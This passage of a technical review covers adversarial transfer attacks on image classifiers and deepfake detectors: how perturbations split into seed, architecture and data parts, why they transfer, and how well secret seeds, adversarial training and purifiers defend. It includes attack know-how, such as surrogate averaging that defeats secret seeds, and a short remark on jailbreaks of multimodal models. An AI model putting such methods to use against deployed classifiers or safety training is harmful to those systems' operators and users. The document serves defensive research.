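To split the shared part further, He and colleagues repeated the procedure one level up, averaging over designs instead of training runs:

$$\delta_{\text{data}} \approx \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\; A\Big(x,\,y,\,\text{average copy of design } i;\ \text{start at } \delta_{\text{shared}}\Big)$$

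$$\delta_{\text{arch}} \approx \delta_{\text{shared}} - \frac{\delta_{\text{shared}}^{\top}\delta_{\text{data}}}{\|\delta_{\text{data}}\|^{2}}\,\delta_{\text{data}}$$

They used four model designs. For each design, they crafted the shared part on four copies of that design and the data part on twelve models, four from each of the other three designs. They then tested everything on newly trained copies of all four designs. In each cell below, the left figure is the success rate on new copies of the same design, and the right figure is the rate on new copies of the other three.

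| Design | Shared part | Data part | Architecture part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.4% / 50.7% | 54.8% / 60.8% | 36.9% / 30.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 62.9% / 47.1% | 57.2% / 55.7% | 43.1% / 26.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 65.7% / 41.9% | 59.5% / 58.3% | 44.8% / 26.2% |
| SENet18 | 53.2% / 49.0% | 54.8% / 63.8% | 38.6% / 29.8% |

The architecture part did better on its own design in all four cases, by between 7 and 19 points. This effect is real but less clean than the one for initialisation. The architecture part fooled the four copies used to craft it between 47.1% and 57.9% of the time, clearly more often than it fooled new copies of the same design, so averaging over four copies evidently does not remove all initialisation effects.

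Other work supports an architecture effect without using the decomposition. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 15 levels. Multi-step examples crafted on either of two VGG networks fooled the other more than 90% of the time, while examples from the ResNets and DenseNets fooled the VGGs at most 58.7% of the time. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations generated by a separate network trained against one ResNet transferred much better to other ResNets than to other architectures.

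Wu and colleagues also found that transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Examples from a DenseNet fooled a VGG 58.7% of the time, while examples from the VGG fooled the DenseNet 15.9% of the time. As they point out, the similarity of two models cannot explain this difference on its own, because similarity is the same in both directions. The decomposition allows for the difference, since the shared part may account for more of the length of one surrogate's perturbations than of another's, and targets also differ in sensitivity. A defender who measures transfer from the target to a public model has therefore not measured the risk of attack, which depends on transfer from the public model to the target.

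### Weak points of the method

The standard method assumes that the parts are perpendicular. He and colleagues argue that unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixel values. They checked this by subtracting α times the projection, where α = 1 is the standard method. The gap between success on the first model and success on the nine averaged copies was widest, at 40.6 points, when α = 1.2. This suggests that the standard method removes slightly too little of the shared part, which fits with an average of nine copies still containing some of their individual quirks.

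However, the evidence for preferring α = 1.2 to α = 1 is weak. In this test, the initialisation part at α = 1 fooled the first model 52.7% of the time and the averaged copies 16.6%, a gap of 36.1 points. In the main experiment, the same calculation gave 60.2% and 19.8%, a gap of 40.4 points. The figures for the ordinary perturbation and the shared part are identical in both, and He and colleagues do not explain the difference. If repeating the calculation can change a result by 7 points, a 4-point advantage for one value of α is little reason to prefer it.

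Their mathematical justification also has a gap. It is reasonable to expect the average of many perturbations to tend towards the shared part, because the initialisation components point in random directions and cancel out. But the justification then equates this average with an attack on the averaged model, on the grounds that the loss of an average equals the average of the losses. This is false for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. If two copies give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss of their average is 0.69 and the average of their losses is 1.20. The experiments show that the procedure still finds perturbations that work on all the copies, but the exact proportions are less trustworthy than the ranking.

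Three of the four designs supplied the models used to craft the data component, and the fourth supplied its starting point. Its success on all four is therefore weak evidence that it would transfer to an entirely new design.

He and colleagues also trained the networks for only ten passes through the data, which is unusually few, to save computing. Their attack failed on almost a third of the images even with full access to the weights of these undefended models. An attack with such access usually succeeds nearly every time on an ordinary undefended classifier, so the experiment probably understates the advantage of having the target's weights.

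### Tests on larger, fully trained models

Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged perturbations from 270 public ImageNet models, using ten copies of the image for each model, each with different random noise added. Averaging the perturbations themselves avoids the doubtful step in the earlier justification. They rescaled the average to about 5 levels per pixel and tested it on four other networks, which classified 81.8% of the 200 unaltered images correctly. A perturbation from one of these networks, a ResNet50, lowered the accuracy of the other three to 63.3%, whereas the averaged perturbation lowered the accuracy of all four to 13.2%. Random noise of the same size had no effect.

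The perturbation computed from ResNet50 reduced that network's accuracy to 0%, and the averaged perturbation reduced it to 13.0%, so the shared part was again almost as damaging as an attack with full access. The 270 models probably include relatives of the test networks, which would make the averaged perturbation look somewhat more effective. People could often recognise the object in the averaged perturbation, which is a clue to what the models share.

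Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet designs using a perturbation budget of 8 levels, and also retrained two of them in different ways. They report the natural logarithm of the transfer success rate in percent, so a score of 4.23 means a success rate of about 69%.

| What differs between surrogate and target | ResNet50 | ViT-S |
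|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 69% | 67% |
| Training settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method, such as how images are varied or labelled | 26% | 31% |
| Architecture (average over 69 designs) | 15% | 15% |

Because the scores are averages of logarithms, the true average rates are somewhat higher, with the largest difference in the last row. The order agrees with He and colleagues in that a new seed disrupts transfer least and a new architecture most. But the third row, a change of training method, does not fit their scheme. They considered it clear that a perturbation could come only from architecture, data or initialisation, and training method is none of these unless "data" includes how the model learns from it. The data component is best read as everything that remains after averaging out the architecture and the seed.

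### What a secret seed gains

A company that has published its training code could retrain the model with a secret random seed and deploy the new version. The gain is the attacker's success rate when using the deployed weights minus their success rate when using copies they train themselves. Measurements by He and colleagues give three estimates of this gain.

| What the attacker has | ResNet18 | ResNet18, every pixel changed to its limit | DenseNet121 |
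|---|---|---|---|
| The target's weights | 68.3% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| One retrained copy | 46.7% | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| Nine retrained copies, averaged | 59.5% | 65.1% | 66.6% |
| Gain from the secret seed against one copy | 21.6 points | 18.8 points | 20.2 points |
| Gain from the secret seed against nine copies | 8.8 points | 4.7 points | 3.4 points |

Against an attacker with one copy, the seed lowers the attack's success rate by about 20 points. The reduction is probably larger with better-trained models. Hwang and colleagues found transfer rates of 67% and 69%, which imply a reduction of around 30 points if an attacker with the weights succeeds almost every time. Most of the advantage disappears against an attacker with nine copies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports a similar pattern for Gmail's file-type classifier, where a new seed cut the attack's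 success rate from 90% to 35%, but additional surrogates recovered most of the loss.

A short calculation shows why the first few copies help most. In the formula of Demontis and colleagues, the damage to the target is proportional to *R*, the cosine between the attacker's direction and the target's gradient. If each copy's gradient consists of a shared part, with fraction *p* of the squared length, and unrelated quirks, then averaging *k* copies gives

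$$R_k = \frac{p}{\sqrt{p + (1-p)/k}}$$

With *p* = 0.135, *R* roughly doubles from 0.135 for one copy to 0.28 for nine, but rises only to 0.32 for twenty and can never exceed √*p*, or 0.37. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports a similar curve for public models, with success rising steadily up to about 20 surrogates and more slowly after that. The formula describes the rise in the loss, so it cannot be converted directly into a success rate.

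The attacker may not need nine training runs. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) collected several networks from a single longer run by repeatedly raising the learning rate and adding noise. On ImageNet, this collection matched four to six separately trained networks with about a third of the computing. Attacks on another ResNet50 succeeded 78.7% of the time with the collection, compared with 47.8% with one ordinary surrogate.

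A secret seed helps even less if the target started from a public pretrained model. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 352 models from 21 families of public base models and compared about 20,000 pairings of surrogate and target. Knowing the base model's weights helped an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the target was tuned. Attacking the base model alone, with no surrogate for the final task, was often nearly as effective as a white-box attack. A new seed for the last stage of training doesn't change the base model, which is the attacker's main source of information, so the estimate applies only to models trained from scratch.

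### What a secret architecture gains

Averaged over the four architectures tested by He and colleagues, an attacker with four models of the target's architecture fooled new models of that architecture 60.3% of the time. With four models of a single different architecture, the attacker succeeded 47.2% of the time, so hiding the architecture lowered the success rate by 13 points. With twelve models spanning three different architectures, the attacker succeeded 56.6% of the time, so hiding it lowered the rate by less than 4 points. The twelve-model comparison favours the attacker, though, because the attacker started from a perturbation made on the target's architecture.

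Gubri and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which the group of surrogates never included the target's design. On ImageNet, examples crafted on one ResNet50 fooled an EfficientNet-B0, a compact network of a different design, only 12.8% of the time. Examples crafted on four networks at once, each of a different design, fooled it 49.7% of the time. When ResNet50 was the target, four surrogates of other designs worked better than one of the same design, succeeding 69.7% of the time rather than 47.8%. One of the four, ResNeXt50, is closely related to ResNet50, which helps explain the size of the difference. Still, a defender should expect an attacker to have a closely related network, because most deployed designs are based on published ones.

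A secret architecture is therefore a strong obstacle to an attacker with one unrelated surrogate, but a modest one to an attacker with several. The attacker can overcome it by downloading more public models, which takes less compute than retraining copies and doesn't require the training code.

### From components to defences

He and colleagues left defences to future work, suggesting that others study how existing defences act on each component. Much of the follow-up has strengthened attacks instead. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, started from the observation that adversarial examples overfit the surrogate's architecture and internal features. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, they used this observation to make examples that transfer better.

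Wu and colleagues made attacks transfer better by averaging the surrogate's gradient over small random changes to the image, which smooths out bumps in the surrogate's loss. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) instead regularises the target model's gradients so that it resists transferred examples. This acts on the whole gradient rather than one component. A defence aimed at the components would have to change the one the target shares with the surrogate, since the target is already insensitive to most of what is specific to the surrogate.

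## What two models must share for a perturbation to transfer

He and colleagues measured how much of a perturbation transfers, but their decomposition does not explain what two models share that lets the same perturbation fool both. Researchers have offered several explanations, which matter to a defender because they call for different changes to the target model. If the shared weaknesses come from patterns in the training data, the defender should change what the model learns, but a wider network might help more if they come from the way a network packs information into a limited space.

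### Fragile patterns in the data

One explanation is that models rely on genuine patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. In the toy classifier, suppose that 60 pixels are each 2.5 levels brighter than average in pictures of cats and 2.5 levels darker in pictures of dogs, but typically vary by about 10 levels from one picture to the next. A single pixel identifies the animal correctly about 60% of the time. If the pixels vary independently, their sum does so about 97% of the time, so a trained model would tend to use it. But an attacker who darkens each pixel by 4 levels lowers the sum by 240, which moves the average cat picture from 150 above the average sum to 90 below it. The same attack would not reverse a pattern that made a pixel 100 levels brighter.

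Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a pattern like the 60-pixel sum a non-robust feature. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, and write the label *y* as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

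$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0}_{\text{useful}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0}_{\text{robustly useful}}$$

The 60-pixel sum has a left-hand average of 150 and a right-hand average of −90, so it is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature. Two models trained on similar data will therefore learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both models.

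To test whether such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 training images so that a classifier gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the images to match. For example, a cat that the classifier now labeled a deer entered the new training set as "deer", although a person would still see a cat. They trained a new model on this data and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. The new model got 43.7% right when each class had one fixed wrong label and 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained on the original data. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help predict the true labels of unaltered images.

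Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the perturbations in the version with random labels also carry faint traces of robust features, which can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy that Goh examined. This alternative explanation applies less to the version with fixed labels, because its robust features point to the wrong class.

In a further test, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-label data made with a single ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from this data, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary model of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that transfer is related to the features models learn.

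If this explanation is right, the defender should stop the model from learning non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model used. A model trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy on both adversarial and unaltered test images. However, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, a defender may be unable to remove the non-robust features without affecting the robust ones.

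### Perturbations that fool only one model

Some adversarial examples exploit no feature that models share. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained eleven copies of a ResNet18 from different random starting weights, then searched for perturbations that made one copy predict a chosen wrong label while the other ten still predicted the correct one. With a budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the targeted copy 98.6% of the time and a newly trained copy 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the targeted copy 99.6% of the time and a new copy 52.1% of the time.

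When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new perturbations, the resulting model classified 2.5% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for PGD perturbations. It gave the deliberately wrong label 75.9% of the time, which shows that it had learned what a person would learn from the mislabelled pictures. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist but argued that they strengthen the case for shared features, because a new model trained on the perturbations that failed to transfer also learned nothing about the true classes.

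Nakkiran also showed how a model can acquire weaknesses that are absent from the data. The task was to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, was fooled by changes of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data produced a robust classifier.

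Removing one model's quirks would therefore do little against transfer attacks, which rely on something else.

### Overlapping directions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Florian Tramèr and co-authors explain transfer geometrically. Many different directions from a given image lead to a wrong answer, and together they span a space with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. If the spaces of two models overlap, a perturbation inside the overlap can fool both. On this account, Nakkiran's perturbations would lie outside the overlap, and averaging over retrained copies, as He and colleagues did, would move a perturbation towards it.

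This account describes the shared part but not its origin, which could be fragile features. If the overlap has many dimensions, an attacker who loses one direction can use another. The defender would therefore have to shrink the overlap as a whole rather than block directions one at a time, for example by training the target so that its gradients differ from those of likely surrogates.

### Features packed into too few dimensions

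A layer of a network often must represent more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for instance, classifies images into 1,000 ImageNet classes using a list of 512 numbers. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and the partial activation interference.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, in which "cat" points at 0°, "dog" at 90° and "grass" at 60°. Adding one unit of grass raises the dog score by cos 30°, or 0.87, and the cat score by cos 60°, or 0.5, so it favours "dog" by 0.37. Adding traces of grass to an image of a cat can therefore help an attacker get it classified as a dog. In another network, where grass points at 30°, the same change favours "cat" by 0.37 and so strengthens the correct label.

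Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) that interference can explain both why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer. They trained small linear networks to find which of several groups of inputs had the largest total, and forced the information through a narrow layer. The directions of PGD perturbations closely matched those predicted from the angles between features, with a cosine between 0.92 and 0.97.

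The researchers then changed how often inputs occurred together in the training data, because a network tends to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less. When the inputs were independent, each training run produced different feature angles, and 5% of attacks transferred between runs. When the inputs came in pairs, 33% transferred. When one pattern of co-occurrence linked all the classes, the runs produced nearly the same angles and 98% of attacks transferred. With as many dimensions as classes, the researchers found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

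The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the angles predicted how a perturbation would affect the scores of classes the attack did not target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. These figures describe the structure of attacks, not how often they transfer. The angles were also similar across random seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. That would help explain why a secret seed offers so little protection against an attacker with several copies.

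A defender might respond by widening the layer before the output or by reducing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Raising weight decay shrank the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and strengthened the link between angles and attacks from 0.14 to 0.79. However, Demontis and colleagues found that regularised targets resist attacks better. Both results can be true, because a closer match between angles and attacks does not by itself make a model easier to fool. A defender should measure adversarial accuracy before changing weight decay in either direction.

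### Rearranging a model's internals

It may seem that a target could escape transfer if its internal representations looked different from the surrogate's. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show why that is not enough. Take a network that computes an internal representation φ(*x*) and multiplies it by weights *w* to get its output. Now rotate the representation by a matrix *Q* and adjust the weights to compensate:

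$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = f(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so a perturbation of the input changes both outputs equally. If an attacker could instead add a perturbation δ directly to the representation, δ would change the first network's output by *w*·δ and the second's by *w*·(*Q*δ). If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the fraction of the change that transfers averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√*H*, or about 4% for 512 dimensions.

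Input attacks transfer perfectly here because the two networks compute the same function. Real networks compute only approximately the same function, but the experiments followed the same pattern. The researchers trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random seed. Input perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the networks used to craft them, or slightly less well. Perturbations of internal layers mostly failed on new networks but occasionally succeeded at the first layer, where the representations had probably diverged least.

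Attacks on models' internals transferred when the models' representations were similar. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and saved 13 versions during training. The versions' representations had cosine similarities above 0.9, and attacks on one version often worked equally well on others. Between independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05 and attacks rarely transferred.

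Stevinson and colleagues use "geometry" to mean the angles between features, while Gupta and colleagues use it to mean the directions themselves. A rotation changes the directions but preserves the angles. An outsider attacks through the input, so only the angles matter, and a defender who rotates or permutes a network's internals without changing its outputs gains no protection against such attacks.

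Earlier studies found that jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give answers its developer forbids, rarely transferred between multimodal models when the attack was in an image. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because an image passes through an adapter trained separately for each model, so changing the image is much like changing an internal representation. Jailbreaks in text did transfer. But a defender should not rely on the adapter for protection, because the image perturbations of Yuan and colleagues did transfer to closed models. Those perturbations misled the models about what a picture showed, which is evidently easier than using the picture to override their safety training.

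### Classifiers with hand-designed features

A perturbation can transfer between models that don't share a network design. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial examples crafted on a neural network, VGG16, against four traditional classifiers. These classifiers used histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed method that summarises a picture by counting the directions of edges in each small area. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, one-step examples cut the classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value.

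Adjusting contrast over larger areas of the picture helped preserve accuracy under attack. A kernel support vector machine was 59.8% accurate under attack with the largest areas, compared with 31.0% with the smallest, but 86.2% accurate on unaltered pictures. AlexNet, a neural network, fell less, from 90% to 77%.

These drops probably overstate the transfer. The tests used altered versions of the training images, which the classifiers had partly memorised. With the smallest areas, the kernel classifier scored 74.3% on its training images but 33.4% on others. Memorised answers may be easy to disturb, and the results include no comparison with random noise. The study also used one surrogate and one dataset. But if even part of the effect is real, it favours the data explanation, because edge counts share no architecture or starting weights with VGG16.

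One-step examples did more damage than PGD examples in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings, and on AlexNet too. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits to the surrogate. This agrees with the earlier finding that most of an ordinary perturbation depends on features specific to the surrogate.

According to Yuan and colleagues, those quirks lie mostly in high frequencies, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. They take this claim from earlier work on a different problem, and their own evidence for it is indirect and varies between targets. If they are right, a filter that blurs fine detail would mainly remove the part of a perturbation that would not fool the target anyway.

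### Sixty deepfake detectors

None of these studies compares the shared factors with one another on the same models. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, did so by training 60 detectors, one for every combination of three choices:

- six backbones, the networks that process the image: three convolutional networks and three transformers
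- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition
- five sets of training fakes: swapped faces, re-enacted faces, fully generated faces, edited faces, or all four

One study tested transfer between 60 fake-image detectors. For each detector, it perturbed 2,000 fake images by up to 8/255 so that the detector would classify them as authentic, then tested them on the other 59. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each attack. The study counted only fakes that the target had detected before the perturbation.

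They ran three attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection, as well as CW-EOT, which computes a perturbation over many slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. AutoAttack and CW-EOT both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector used to craft the examples. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.52%, but an attacker who can draw on a varied pool of surrogates does far better than these averages.

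Two detectors with the same backbone may also share their pretraining, so a plain average could mislead, and the researchers matched the pairs instead. To isolate the backbone's effect, they fixed the pretraining and training data of both surrogate and target, compared pairs with the same backbone to pairs with different ones, and averaged the differences over all such groups. They did the same for the other factors. The table gives the percentage points that sharing each factor adds to the transfer success rate, with 95% confidence intervals.

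| Shared factor | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Same pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Same training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Same family, different backbone | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

All eight effects are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. A defender who tested only with AutoAttack would conclude that the backbone matters most and the training data hardly at all. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared backbone gives detectors similar sensitivities to small changes, while shared data leads them to learn the same fragile cues. They did not measure gradients or representations, so this is a conjecture. Still, computing a perturbation over many altered copies of an image could plausibly remove details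 that work only on one backbone, leaving more of what comes from the data.

Part of the backbone effect may come from starting weights, because detectors with the same backbone and the same pretraining began from the same pretrained weights. Each combination had only one training run, so the confidence intervals do not cover the variation between runs. Many of the detectors were also weak outside their speciality. On a mixture of all four kinds of fake, the detectors ranked a random fake above a random real image 75.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

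Experiments by Arakelyan and colleagues with fine-tuned models further support the pretraining result. Mamede and colleagues propose testing whether adversarially trained base models would reduce transfer to the detectors built on them.

### From shared factors to defences

Even if sharing a factor helps attacks transfer between two models, changing that factor in the deployed model may not stop them, because the attacker might be able to make the same change to the surrogate. In the table, "inference" marks defences that follow from the explanations above but that these studies did not test.

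| What the models share | Possible defence | Evidence that sharing it helps transfer | Evidence for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features learned from the data | Train the target not to rely on them | Strong: Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran both link transfer to learnable features | Tested: training on images with mainly robust features made a model more robust |
| Sensitive directions | Train the target so that its gradients differ from those of likely surrogates | Moderate: clear in small models, less so for large perturbations | Tested on small digit classifiers |
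| Angles between packed features | Widen the layer before the output, or limit weight decay | Strong in toy models, indirect in image classifiers (Stevinson and colleagues) | Inference for image classifiers |
| Directions of internal representations | Rotate or permute the target's internals | Matters only for attacks on the internals (Gupta and colleagues) | Proved useless against input attacks if the outputs stay the same |
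| Pretrained base | Use a private base or an adversarially trained one | Strong: 9.39 or 21.25 points (Mamede and colleagues), plus the results on fine-tuned models | Inference |
| Backbone | Keep the design secret or choose an unusual one | Strong, but the size depends on the attack: 22.34 or 13.48 points | Partly tested: hiding the design helps much less against several surrogates |
| Training data | Collect private data of a different kind | Moderate: 3.19 or 19.03 points, with weak support from hand-designed features (Hsain and colleagues) | Inference |
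| Weaknesses at low frequencies | Make the target less sensitive to broad, smooth changes | Weak: indirect and varies between targets (Yuan and colleagues) | Inference |

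## Adversarial training and input cleaning

Adversarial training and input purification can protect a model even if the defender does not know which weakness it shares with likely surrogates. Adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to small perturbations in general, and a purifier cleans each input before it reaches the model. Both work well against perturbations crafted on undefended models. They do worse when the attacker's surrogate has a similar defence, and such surrogates are easy to get because researchers publish their defences.

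### How adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues stated adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each training image *x* with label *y*, the inner problem is to find the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss *L* the most. A few steps of PGD on the current model approximate this perturbation. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters θ to lower the loss on these perturbed images. This adjustment changes which perturbations are most effective against the model, so the next batch needs new ones. Each PGD step requires another pass through the network, which makes adversarial training several times slower than ordinary training.

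For the toy classifier, the inner problem has an exact answer. If *y* is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and $x_i$ is a pixel's brightness relative to the average, the worst perturbation leaves a score of

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\; y\sum_i w_i(x_i+\delta_i) \;=\; y\sum_i w_i x_i \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Each of the 60 fragile pixels is 2.5 levels brighter than average in pictures of cats. A weight *w* on such a pixel raises the correct answer's score by 2.5*w* on average, but an attacker who can change each pixel by ε levels can lower the score by ε*w*. Adversarial training with ε = 4 pushes the weight towards zero, because the attacker can subtract more than the pixel adds. With ε = 2, the pixel adds more than the attacker can subtract, so the model keeps the weight, and an attacker who later uses 4 levels can reverse its effect. The model keeps a pattern 100 levels strong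 in both cases.

Adversarial training should therefore mainly reduce the damage done by the data component of a perturbation. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, because fragile patterns help models classify them. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) compared public models of many designs. On CIFAR-10, the defended models averaged 87.7% accuracy on unaltered inputs and the undefended ones 94.0%. On ImageNet, the averages were 71.7% and 75.8%.

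### Transfer attacks on robust ImageNet models

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested how well robust models withstand black-box attacks. They ran nine transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and an ordinary network as the surrogate. LGV, one of the strongest attacks, fooled an ordinary ResNet50 90.1% of the time. None of the nine fooled an adversarially trained ResNet50 more than 3% of the time, or more than 18% when the limit was raised to 16/255.

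Newer robust models did better still. The transfer attacks succeeded between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time against Swin-L, the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard when Djilani and colleagues ran their tests. Swin-L's training combined adversarial examples with heavy data augmentation and large-scale pretraining. The second-ranked defence blends a robust model with an ordinary one to recover accuracy on clean inputs. It matched Swin-L against white-box attacks, but a basic transfer attack succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, compared with 0.6% for Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model causes this gap because it resembles the attacker's surrogate.

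They then replaced the surrogate with an adversarially trained network of the same design. The basic attack's success on Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.9%, about a third of what a white-box attack achieved. On an ordinary ResNet50, it fell from 51.6% to 16.0%. The gradients of robust targets also aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary surrogates, even across very different architectures. In the terms of Demontis and colleagues, adversarial training lowers a model's sensitivity *S* but raises its alignment *R* with other robust models.

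A robust surrogate helped LGV very little. LGV first retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, which removed its robustness and left it with 0% accuracy under white-box attack. A defender who tests with a robust surrogate should check that the surrogate is still robust after any retraining by the attack.

Fenaux and colleagues found the same effect in a larger study of nine attacks and 181 models, but the gains were smaller. Against defended targets on ImageNet at 4/255, attacks built on defended surrogates did 1.71 points more damage than attacks built on undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks built on even the weakest of three defended surrogates did 4.61 points more.

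### How purifiers work

A purifier *g* sits in front of the classifier *f*, so the service returns *f*(*g*(*x*)). The defender can add one without retraining the classifier.

| Purifier | What it does to the image | What it should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging or Gaussian filter | Replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood | Changes that differ from one pixel to the next |
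| JPEG compression | Breaks the image into coarse and fine patterns and rounds away much of the fine detail | The same, plus some real detail |
| Learned denoiser | Uses a trained network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it | Perturbations like those in its training set |
| Diffusion model | Adds random noise, then removes it step by step to produce a plausible image | Anything too faint to survive the noise |

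Filters and JPEG compression probably remove mainly the initialisation component, if Yuan and colleagues are right about fine detail. A learned denoiser can in principle remove the data component too, but one trained on a single model's perturbations also learns that model's quirks. Diffusion models do not depend on any particular surrogate and can remove part of every component, but a broad, smooth change may survive the noise they add.

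*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares several of these defences against examples crafted on four ordinary networks at once. The examples succeeded 93.8% of the time against the learned denoiser NRP, 63.0% against HGD, another learned denoiser, 43.4% against an adversarially trained classifier, and 20.6% against the diffusion purifier DiffPure.

### A denoiser trained on many models

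Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MAPE*, tried to make a learned denoiser less dependent on one surrogate. Their denoiser *E*, with parameters ζ, estimates the perturbation in an image $\tilde x$ and subtracts it, and training judges the result by whether a fixed classifier then gives the right label:

$$\hat x=\tilde x-E(\tilde x),\qquad \min_{\zeta}\;L(\theta_r,\,\hat x,\,y)$$

The classifier with parameters $\theta_r$ also supplies the perturbations. After every batch, training switches to another of ten public classifiers. The choice favors classifiers that have been used less often and whose outputs differ from those of the last one. The perturbation budget varies at random between 4/255 and 12/255.

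Training the denoiser on perturbations from more classifiers made it less specialised. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a denoiser trained on one classifier's perturbations was 7.2 points less accurate against an unfamiliar surrogate than against that classifier. Training on perturbations from ten classifiers reduced the gap to 1.7 points. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on Mini-ImageNet under several attacks at 8/255.

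| Defence | Unaltered images | Examples from unfamiliar public networks | Examples from retrained copies of the defended system | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.4–17.6% | 1.1–13.4% | 0.0–11.7% |
| Adversarial training | 58.4% | 55.6–57.3% | 29.0–32.3% | 15.4–21.4% |
| MAPE | 74.9% | 68.8–75.3% | 51.3–63.6% | 0.1–22.0% |

MAPE loses almost no accuracy on clean inputs, and it defends far better than adversarial training against black-box attackers who use ordinary convolutional networks as surrogates. Its accuracy fell to between 64.3% and 65.9% when the surrogate was a vision transformer, a type of model not included in its training. Most of the white-box attacks reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

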